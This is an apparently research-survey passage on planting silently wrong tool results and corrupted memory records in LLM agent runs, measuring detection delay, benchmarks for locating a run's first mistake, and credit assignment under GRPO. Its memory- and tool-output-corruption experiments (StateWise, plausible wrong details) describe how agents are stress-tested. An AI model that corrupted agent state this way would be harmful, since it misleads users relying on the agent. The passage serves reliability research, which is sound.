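Suppose an experimenter has recorded a clean version of the invoice run, in which the rate is 4.70 and the invoice is correct. The experimenter next lists where the agent first uses each tool result. The tax number below is an invented addition to the example.

| Tool result | Arrives at step | First used at step | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 3 | 19 | 16 |
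| Client's tax number | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| Purchase order's reference number | 27 | 28 | 1 |

Corrupting each of these values in turn would give three distances, but a wrong tax number may be easier or harder to spot than a wrong exchange rate. It is better to corrupt only one value and change when it arrives. The fourteen steps between saving the rate and using it don't depend on the rate, so the experimenter can put them before the lookup. The rate then arrives at step 17 instead of step 3, and the agent still multiplies at step 19, so the distance falls from 16 to 2.

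In this comparison, the wrong value also arrives later in the run, which could affect the result on its own. A second comparison can keep the lookup at step 3 and move the multiplication from step 19 to step 5. An effect that appears in both comparisons is probably due to the distance between the lookup and the multiplication.

An experiment on delay also needs a rule for what counts as a use. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts any message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on the affected fact, including correct uses. Under that rule, saving the rate in the notes at step 4 could count as the first use, so the experiment should exclude steps that only copy a value.

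The experimenter now changes the tool's answer at step 3 to 4.98 and chooses where the live part begins. If the agent runs live from step 4, it can question the rate at any time, but it may reorder its work, which would change the distance. If the replay continues through step 18, the distance is fixed, but the agent can't object before step 19. The experimenter must then replace 4.70 with 4.98 in the saved note and everywhere else in the record, or the history will contradict itself. The early start is closer to ordinary use, while the late start isolates how the agent treats an old value when it is about to use it.

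Total error latency is a poor measure for comparing distances because it includes the distance itself. If the failure always comes 11 steps after first use, latency will be 13 steps at a distance of 2 and 27 steps at a distance of 16, even if the agent is equally careful at both. It is more informative to measure the share of runs in which the agent catches the error before using the value, and the lag from first use to detection or failure.

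### Keeping other causes out

A planted fault never occurs if the agent doesn't call the chosen tool. Counting such a run as a test of the fault would make the agent look more robust than it is, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* excludes 226 of its 1,920 trials for this reason. Replaying the recorded steps up to the fault largely avoids this problem, because the record already contains the chosen call. The altered result must also differ from the original, a condition that *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) applies to corrupted tool outputs.

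A fault can also be triggered without affecting the outcome. Porpodas's *ZOFI* (2019) describes the standard hardware procedure, which is to run a program once normally and then hundreds or thousands of times with a random bit flipped. If a run finishes normally with unchanged output, the fault counts as masked. In agents, masking depends heavily on what is corrupted. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examines runs with a single error in the record of which tasks were finished and which depended on others. A false "done" mark was fatal in all 12 runs, while a missing dependency was fatal in none of 16.

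An experimenter can test in advance whether a value matters. Hu and colleagues altered intermediate values in their workflows, re-ran the workflows, and kept only those in which at least half of the changes affected a later check or the final result. Some runs will still mask the error, and experimenters should report these as a separate outcome at each distance. The agent has more opportunities to overwrite a value during a longer wait, so dropping masked runs could distort the comparison between distances.

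Runs also differ when nothing is wrong. Chawla and Koul note that a model's replies can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and that tools may read data that has changed between runs. A failure after a planted fault might therefore have happened anyway. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026), a study of failures that spread through distributed systems, compares each injected run with a run of the same test without the injection and attributes only the additional errors to the fault.

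For agents, the best comparison starts both runs from the same point. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves a coding agent's history and workspace partway through a task, then continues once unchanged and once with a change to the project or the task. The two continuations share the same earlier steps, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance in the later steps. An experiment on delay therefore needs many continuations with 4.70 and many with 4.98.

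Finally, a later tool result may expose the corruption by accident. He et al. recorded when this happened in 1,191 faulted runs of agents handling airline bookings and shop orders. In one type of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. A tool result showed the unchanged reservation before the agent first used the false report in 17 of those 101 runs, afterwards in 27, and never in the other 57.

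The same fault can thus be a different test for different agents. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the contradicting record before first use in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. Removing a cue to read the reservation back raised reliance on the false report from 76 of 115 runs to 115 of 115. A longer gap between the fault and its effect gives such evidence more time to appear, so an experiment on delay should record when it appears and, where possible, keep it out of the steps in between. Otherwise, agents may seem to handle old errors well only because they happened to see the correct value.

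### Runs that end before the error shows

Suppose ten runs contain the same planted error. In five of them, the error becomes visible after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps. The other five end 10 steps after the error was planted, with no sign of it. The mean of the five observed delays is 6 steps, but this leaves out the runs in which the error stayed hidden longest. Statisticians call the delays in those runs censored, meaning that they are known only to exceed 10 steps.

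The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier survival estimate. It gives the share of errors still hidden after lag $t$ as

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of errors that show at lag $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of runs still under observation, with the error hidden, just before then.

| Lag | Runs under observation | Errors that show | Share still hidden |
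|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The median lag is 10, the first lag at which no more than half of the errors are still hidden. If one fewer error had become visible, the data would show only that the median is above 10. The true mean is unknown because the errors in the five censored runs were still hidden at lag 10. Counting those runs as lags of exactly 10 gives a mean of 8, which is too low.

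In this example, counting the hidden errors gives the same shares as the formula, because no run is cut off before lag 10. The formula becomes useful when runs end at different times. If two of the five censored runs had ended at lag 5, they would count as under observation at lags 2 and 4 but not later, and the estimated share still hidden after lag 10 would be 0.4 rather than 0.5.

The estimate assumes that censored runs are otherwise like the runs that continue. This is usually true when a fixed step limit ends the run, but it may not be when a crash does. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had cut many runs short, and if the filter tends to stop a particular kind of run, the remaining runs are a biased sample. Masked errors need separate treatment, because censoring implies that the error might still have shown later, which can't happen once the agent has overwritten the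 wrong value.

Hu and colleagues traced 619 failures of desktop agents and report that errors became evident a median of 17 steps after the mistake. They treat the delay as unobserved if the run ends before the error becomes evident. A median of only the observed delays would be too short, as the mean of 6 is in the example.

### Studies that vary the timing

No published study appears to have varied only the distance between a wrong tool result and its first use. The closest study is by Hu and colleagues, who let an agent take over another agent's failed run 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the mistake, without warning it. At every handover point, each of the six agents tested noticed the inherited errors in at most 44.0% of cases and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks within three attempts.

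However, the takeover depth counts steps since the mistake, and the first agent may have used the wrong value several times before the takeover. The mix of errors also changes with depth, since the test has 602 starting points at depth 0 and only 231 at depth 25. *ParaRecover* (2026) similarly distinguishes between errors from the previous round and errors that have spread over several rounds, but its harder level also contains several errors at once.

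Huang and colleagues introduce their changes at nine positions before the first action in a reference solution that depends on the change, so later changes leave less time before they matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both continuations 20 percentage points less often with changes at the last three positions than at the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 15 points less often. GLM-5.3-Flash did 3 points better with late changes. Having more time before the change mattered seems to have helped the strongest agents, but they did not have to follow the reference solution, so the actual time may have been different. When the change made earlier evidence out of date, none of the 17 systems succeeded in both continuations at any of the nine positions.

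Other experiments corrupt an agent's memory. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) altered one memory record in each of 150 coding tasks, for example by marking a protected branch of a project as unprotected. The share of correct and safe outcomes fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and unsafe actions rose from none to 42.7%. Deleting the record instead gave 45.3% correct outcomes, because the agent then lacked information it needed. In sequences of four tasks where only the memory carried over, agents with a corrupted record completed 1% of the last three tasks, compared with 92% for those with a correct one. An error in memory can therefore persist well beyond the task in which it arose, but *StateWise* did not vary the delay before the agent first used the corrupted record.

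Plausible errors in notes also do more damage than obvious ones. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its memory overnight from a partly corrupted record of its conversations. The agent was later tested on questions for which some passages containing the answer had been corrupted and at least one was intact. It answered 79% correctly when the corruption was random text, but 40% when it was plausible wrong details. For one conversation history, the agent's memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted when the corruption was random text, and only one when it was wrong details.

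In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered an agent's memory at different points in otherwise successful research runs. Right after planning, the agent followed the altered plan. Later in the run, it often noticed an altered fact, because the search results behind that fact were still in its conversation. After a reset that cleared the conversation and kept only the memory, it never recovered. The paper does not report how often each outcome occurred. It calls errors introduced after a reset undetectable in principle, although an agent with a search tool could look the fact up again. Distance may therefore matter partly because old evidence is no longer in the agent's conversation. That would not explain the invoice run, where the evidence behind the saved rate is the tool's own wrong answer.

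## Whether models can find the step where a run went wrong

An experimenter who plants an error knows which step caused the failure, but developers who want to learn from ordinary failures have to find that step first. Agents produce far more long runs than people can read, so several research groups have tested whether language models can find it. The models' scores range from under 10% to nearly perfect, partly because the tests differ in which step the model has to identify.

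### The first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues labelled the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. The runs included 1,851 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks (which they call computer use), 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Two people searched each run independently and agreed fairly well on the step where the first mistake occurred (kappa 0.73).

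A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes something, rather than just read. The decision must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. It must also lead away from any path that could still solve the task, although the annotators can't have applied this last condition strictly, because 343 runs contained a mistake and solved the task anyway. Only the agent's thoughts and actions can be mistakes, not what the environment returns.

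Agents failed to recover from most first mistakes, and noticing a mistake hardly helped. In both software engineering and computer use, recovery rates for noticed and unnoticed mistakes differed by at most two percentage points. Feedback from the environment probably matters more. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of tasks, since a failing test often exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of tasks.

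Wrong steps also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The figures for computer use were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors that cause further errors would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because wrong steps would be concentrated in the hard runs even if none of them caused the next. A language model also sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, which gives better evidence that errors propagate. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A second model's sorting agreed only moderately with the first's.

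About 84% of failed runs in these two domains ended on a step that looked correct. This figure seems to include runs with no labelled mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. Across all three domains, 588 failed runs (43%) had no labelled mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually, without a turning point.

### Six models as judges

Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 of these runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They gave six models the full record of each run and asked them to identify the first mistake or state that there was none. The table covers only failed runs.

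| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Software: judged to contain a mistake | Computer use: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 73.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 66.2% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62.1% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 24.6% |

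The exact scores depend on both detecting a failure and locating it, because a judge that labels a run clean cannot name the right step. Claude Opus 4.6 did not flag two thirds of the failed software runs. It found the exact step in about 23% of those it did flag, close to GPT-5.5's 27%. GPT-5.5 flagged more failures but also raised more false alarms. About two in five of the software runs it flagged were in fact correct.

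All six judges did better on the biology runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of 38 failures. Those runs averaged about 12 steps, compared with 28 for the failed software runs. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may score higher on the same test.

### Scout

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to read a whole run, reason about each step, and label it correct or incorrect. The human labels came without explanations, so Gemini 3 Flash wrote explanations for them. It was given the correct label for every step and had to rewrite its analysis until its own labels matched. Scout first learned to imitate 1,904 of these analyses. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that agreed with the human labels.

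If Scout is rewarded only when every label is right, one wrong label in a 30-step run reduces the reward to zero, so Scout almost never receives any. One alternative is to average two recalls: $R_c$, the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and $R_i$, the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. But in a run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones, a model that labels every step correct has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, so it receives 0.5 without finding any mistakes. Scout's reward multiplies the two recalls instead, which gives that model a reward of 0.

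| Scout's labels | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two mistakes found, three false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The product has a weakness early in training, when Scout may find no mistakes at all. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group of four analyses that all earn zero. The full reward for a failed run is therefore

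$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout is right about the run as a whole and 0 otherwise. For a run without mistakes, the product is undefined, and Scout earns that part of the reward only if it labels every step correct.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and it could still locate them in the biology runs, a domain absent from its training. It also improved results when it chose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the success rates were 78.0% for Scout's choices, 75.8% for Gemini's and 75.6% for a single attempt. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain over a single attempt on that benchmark is seven or eight tasks.

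These gains are weak evidence that a model can find the step where a run went wrong. Scout chose among attempts by ranking them on the probability that the whole run was correct, and a model could do that well without knowing where the failed attempts went wrong.

### A wrong tool result need not be a mistake

No step in the invoice run clearly meets all three conditions. At step 3 the agent sensibly asks a currency tool for the exchange rate. The tool's wrong answer is an observation, so nobody judges it. Saving the rate of 4.98 at step 4, multiplying by it at step 19 and approving the total at step 24 are all reasonable given the evidence the agent has. The first evidence against the rate appears at step 27, when the purchase order shows 47,000 ringgit. An annotator might blame the agent for carrying on after that, but the approval has already made a correct invoice impossible, so even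 this step may not meet the third condition. Without the purchase order, every step in the run would probably count as correct.

Annotators have some room to disagree because Rahman and colleagues' list of failure types includes proceeding without verification. An annotator who thinks a careful agent should confirm exchange rates could mark step 4 or step 24, though the definition doesn't require it. Some of the 588 failures without a labelled mistake may have begun with a plausible wrong result that the agent accepted, but it is impossible to tell from the labels how many.

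Judging steps this way makes sense because a label based on hindsight would blame the agent for trusting a tool that is usually right, and would mark the same decision correct in one run and wrong in the next. But the definition makes TRAVERSE a poor test of whether a model can find silent corruption. The problem also affects Scout, because if the annotators labelled step 4 correct, training would lower Scout's reward for flagging it. Anyone who used such labels to reward an agent's individual steps would have to give the agent a separate incentive to check.

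### Changing a step and running the task again

Causal location asks a different question, namely whether the run would have succeeded if one step had been different. Who&When, whose runs Wang and colleagues later re-annotated, defines the decisive step in this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use the same definition. In a failed run $\tau$, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction is enough to turn failure into success:

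$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \Omega(\mathcal{R}(\tau, t, a'_t)) = 1\,\}.$$

Here $a'_t$ is a corrected action at step $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ replaces the original action with it and continues the run from there, and $\Omega$ is 1 if the new run succeeds. The criterion does not depend on whether the original action was reasonable.

The definition requires an experiment, but attribution on Who&When usually means reading the record and imagining the experiment's result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished run cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

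*AgenTracer* produces labels by experiment. DeepSeek-R1 receives a failed run and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system continues the run from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive one. A second procedure corrupts a random action in a successful run and keeps the result if the run fails. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems.

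A correction at step 1 of the invoice run could send the agent straight to the central bank's website, and the run would succeed. Under the definition alone, step 1 would then be the decisive step, even though nothing had gone wrong there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues guard against this by asking for the smallest change that repairs an error in the step itself. The label then depends on what DeepSeek-R1 classifies as an error, so it still involves some judgement.

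They used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model, also with GRPO. The reward for naming the step is highest for an exact answer and falls to 0.61 for an answer one step away and 0.14 for two. The table shows how often models named the exact decisive step on Who&When without seeing the correct solution. The hand-crafted part of Who&When comes from Magentic-One, and the rest from automatically generated teams of agents.

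| Model | Hand-crafted | Automatically generated |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 21.9% |

The hand-crafted part has only 58 runs, so AgenTracer-8B's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 there amounts to one run. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the other part. Matching a much larger model is still a good result. A later method, *RAFFLES* (2026), organises the search around a judge model and reached over 20% on the hand-crafted part and over 50% on the other.

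One of the *AgenTracer* examples closely resembles a silently wrong tool result. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. The web search agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the error became apparent only at step 11. Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a program error at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4's answer suggested a deeper cause, and AgenTracer-8B identified step 2.

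### Why some benchmarks are easy

Models score far higher on some newer tests. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and injecting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection for training, only errors that turn success into failure are kept. By October 2026, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) had left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated".

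*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that reveal the faulty step, so high scores on it do not mean that models have become good at finding natural mistakes. In runs from the agent ALFAgent, the injection left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

On some benchmarks, a method can also find the faulty step from its position alone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined labelled runs of customer-service agents on the benchmark τ-bench. A rule that always named the last step was right in 88% of one set and 96% of another. On Who&When, by contrast, the average labelled step lies 46% of the way through the hand-crafted runs and 37% of the way through the others. A score therefore means little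 without the score that a simple guess at the position would get on the same benchmark.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

*ReplayRCA* avoids labels altogether. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds and handle product recalls. Each model had to name one step and one replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. It also did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates,

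$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t),$$

where $a'$ is the replacement, $a_t$ is the original action, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$th continuation succeeds.

When the software replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, the test would have counted those successes as due to the diagnosis. Even after this correction, the models did fairly well. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3. The confidence intervals extend about ten points on each side, and no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

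These results look better than those on TRAVERSE, but the models are newer and the task is more forgiving. The models were told that each run had failed, and they got credit for any repair that worked. The failed runs came from small agents that failed the same task repeatedly, so the scores may not carry over to the occasional failures of stronger agents.

A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, the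 copies matched the original run in all 24 states. The final outcome was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed sequence of decisions instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real agent.

### The origin and the best step to repair

Canale and Soulis give an example in which an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. The run could be repaired by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by issuing the right refund at step 40. The failure began at step 5, but the later repair may be more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent applying the policy correctly 35 steps after reading it. But if the agent has already issued several wrong refunds by then because it didn't know the policy, correcting one of them won't be enough.

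The replays show that a failed run can be fixed at more than one step. In one run, the agent sent the customer a faulty email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and four or five of each model's five continuations then succeeded, compared with one for the placebo. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead made the agent look up an order at step 34. Three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of these answers wrong.

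The definitions also disagree about the invoice run.

| What one looks for | Definition | Step in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Causal origin | Where the error that led to the failure began | 3, in the tool's answer |
| First mistake | The agent's earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence it had | None before 27, perhaps none at all |
| Decisive step | The earliest action whose correction leads to success | 3, if using a different source counts as a correction |
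| Best step to repair | Where one changed action most improves the chance of success | Somewhere from 3 to 24 |

Step 24 is the last candidate for a repair because a second lookup there would replace the approval. A lookup at step 19, just before the multiplication, might work better than one at step 4 because the agent would use the new rate before it could forget it. Only repeated runs could show whether it does work better.

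Even an experiment can miss the tool's error if it changes only the agent's action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that resamples the agent's action at a given step and measures how the outcomes change. At step 3, the agent would probably call the same currency tool and receive 4.98 again, so the step would seem to make no difference. The method also lets the experimenter replace an observation. Changing 4.98 to 4.70 while keeping the agent's action the same would show that the tool's answer was the cause, but the experimenter would first have to suspect the rate and know the correct one.

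## Why delay makes credit assignment harder

Developers can search a few failed runs for the faulty step, but training a model can take tens of thousands of runs. Most training methods therefore apply the single score given at the end of a run to everything the agent did, without looking for the faulty step.

### One score for every step

Suppose a run $\tau$ consists of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and tool results $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and earns a reward $R(\tau)$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's parameters $\theta$ determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ that it takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. The probability of the whole run is

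$$P_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The aim of training is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make one action more likely, and the same $R(\tau)$ multiplies all of them. The tool's probabilities do not appear because they do not depend on $\theta$. The update can therefore raise or lower only the probabilities of the agent's actions, even if the tool's answer decided the outcome.

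In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, so that an action becomes more likely only if the run went better than expected. GRPO takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s},$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, train a tutoring agent this way, with eight attempts per task. Everything the agent writes during an attempt receives the same $A_i$, however many steps the attempt has, and tool outputs receive none.

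### One corrupted attempt in eight

Suppose the agent attempts the invoice task eight times. The currency tool returns 4.98 in one attempt and 4.70 in the other seven, and the agent never checks. The corrupted attempt fails and the others succeed. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875\times0.125}\approx0.331$, so

$$A_{\text{failed}}=\frac{0-0.875}{0.331}\approx-2.65,\qquad A_{\text{successful}}=\frac{1-0.875}{0.331}\approx+0.38.$$

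All 30 steps of the failed attempt receive −2.65, including reading the timesheets and tax details, which the agent did just as well as in the other seven attempts. Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives −2.47 for the failed attempt and +0.35 for the others. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) obtains these same two values when a faulty grader marks a correct attempt as failed.

The damage is smaller than it looks from these numbers. The eight advantages add up to zero, so if all eight attempts take the same action after the same history, the effects on that action cancel. But the histories differ from step 3 onwards, and attempts also vary in wording and order. If the corrupted attempt read the tax details before the timesheets, the update makes that order less likely. In other groups, the corrupted attempt will have used the opposite order, so these effects average out, but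 only over many attempts.

### The same corruption in all eight

Now suppose the tool returns 4.98 in every attempt, a check always leads to a correct invoice, and the agent checks with probability 0.02. The probability that none of the eight attempts includes a check is $0.98^8\approx0.85$. In about 85% of groups, every attempt therefore fails and earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

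In nearly all the remaining groups, exactly one attempt includes a check. Its steps receive +2.65 and those of the other attempts receive −0.38. This strongly reinforces checking, but it reinforces everything else the agent did in that attempt just as strongly. About one group in seven is like this, or about one in 134 if the tool is wrong in only one task in twenty. The difficulty fades as checks become common. If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of including a check, only 6% of groups contain none.

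Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model to run a simulated back office in which a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong, mostly with a visible error but sometimes with an outdated or shortened result. In some training runs, each attempt had its own random faults, while in others, all eight attempts in a group shared the same faults. Every attempt in a group received the same reward in 52 to 54% of groups with shared faults, compared with about 13% of groups with separate faults.

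Despite the lost groups, the agents trained with shared faults did slightly better in the final test with faults, succeeding in 66.8% of trials compared with 61.8% for the others. When attempts meet the same faults, a difference in reward depends more on what the agent did. The advantage appeared in all three pairs of training runs but ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points, and the experiment did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning.

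### The number of steps

Plain GRPO gives every step in a run the same score, so it makes no difference whether the decisive step is the third or the twenty-ninth. But longer runs make the gradient estimate noisier. If only one step affects the outcome, the contributions from the other steps average to zero over many attempts, but each adds noise to any single attempt. If these contributions are uncorrelated, their variances add, so 300 irrelevant steps produce ten times the variance of 30, and training needs about ten times as many attempts for an equally precise estimate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, also reports that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as runs get longer.

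A noisy estimate scatters widely around the right value but becomes more precise with more attempts, whereas a biased estimate stays wrong on average however many attempts one collects. Crediting every action with the later outcome is noisy but unbiased, as Mesnard, Weber and colleagues explain in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Sakib proves that random tool faults don't change this for a method that only subtracts the group mean. With eight attempts, the average update is 7/8 of the correct one and points in the right direction, whether or not the attempts share their faults. The proof does not cover dividing by the standard deviation, which can introduce some bias.

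Discounting reduces noise but introduces bias. It multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps after an action by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

| Steps between action and reward | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (from the lookup to the invoice) | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, an action 50 steps before the end receives about 8% of the final reward. Discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards, but it also reduces the benefit of an early check, while the extra steps for the check come immediately. An agent that maximises discounted reward may therefore skip a check that would raise its success rate.

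Another approach is to learn a value estimate, $V(h_t)$, which predicts the final reward from the history so far. Training can then credit or penalise an action according to whether $V$ rises or falls after it. Temporal-difference learning adjusts each estimate towards the next one, so information about a failure moves back through the run gradually. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to remove the bias in these estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

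### A cause that was not the agent's action

Reinforcement-learning researchers often describe this difficulty as telling skill from luck. In Mesnard and colleagues' example, Alice plays football badly, but a strong teammate she has never met wins the game for them. A learner that credits every action with the result will reinforce Alice's mistakes. The corrupted invoice run is the reverse case, where a sensible agent has bad luck with a tool. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) formalises the distinction by treating the environment's randomness as the actions of an imaginary second agent and giving that agent its own share of the return.

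Luck can account for a large part of the difference between attempts. In Sakib's back office, where faults were deliberately frequent, the faults alone explained 33 to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44 to 53% afterwards. Agents can learn despite some bad luck, at least when it is visible. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), tools randomly returned errors during training saying they were unavailable. Low error rates did little harm, but at 10% the trained agents did clearly worse, even in tests where all the tools worked.

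### A wrong value that looks right

A plausible wrong rate can mislead a learned value estimate just as it misleads the agent.

Suppose the currency tool returns a wrong rate in 10% of runs, and the agent checks the rate in 2% of runs, just before the multiplication at step 19. A run fails exactly when the rate is wrong and the agent doesn't check it. Before the agent decides whether to check, the chance of success is $0.98\times0.9+0.02\times1=0.902$. If the estimator can't distinguish a wrong rate from a right one, its best possible predictions are as follows.

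| Point in the run | Right rate, no check | Wrong rate, no check | Either rate, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lookup at step 3 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| After step 19 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| After the purchase order at step 27 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

In the corrupted run without a check, the estimate stays level when the agent accepts the rate and falls from 0.9 to 0 when the purchase order contradicts the total. The drop comes 24 steps after the error began, just after the agent opens the purchase order, which was a sensible action. In runs with the right rate, opening the order raises the estimate by 0.1. The rise and the drop cancel on average, because $0.9\times0.1=0.1\times0.9$.

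Shen and colleagues' prefix value would fall at step 3, because every restarted run contains the wrong rate. But a learned estimate has to rely on what usually follows similar-looking histories.

The estimator can still learn that checking this tool helps, because its input includes whether a check took place. Checked histories always lead to success, while unchecked ones do so 90% of the time. The check therefore receives credit of $1-0.902=+0.098$, and going ahead without one receives $-0.002$. The agent doesn't need to know which rates are wrong to learn this, but it needs a lot of data. If checks made no difference, 29 checked runs would all succeed with a probability of just under 5%, so it takes about that many to show an effect. At a checking rate of 2%, 29 checks require about 1,450 runs.

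### Return redistribution

Return redistribution moves the final reward to the steps at which the outcome became predictable. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network to predict the final return at every step and use the changes in its prediction as rewards:

$$\tilde r_t=\hat G(h_{t+1})-\hat G(h_t).$$

The step rewards over a run add up to the final prediction minus the initial one, because the intermediate predictions cancel. A correction at the end accounts for any prediction error. The total reward of each run therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy.

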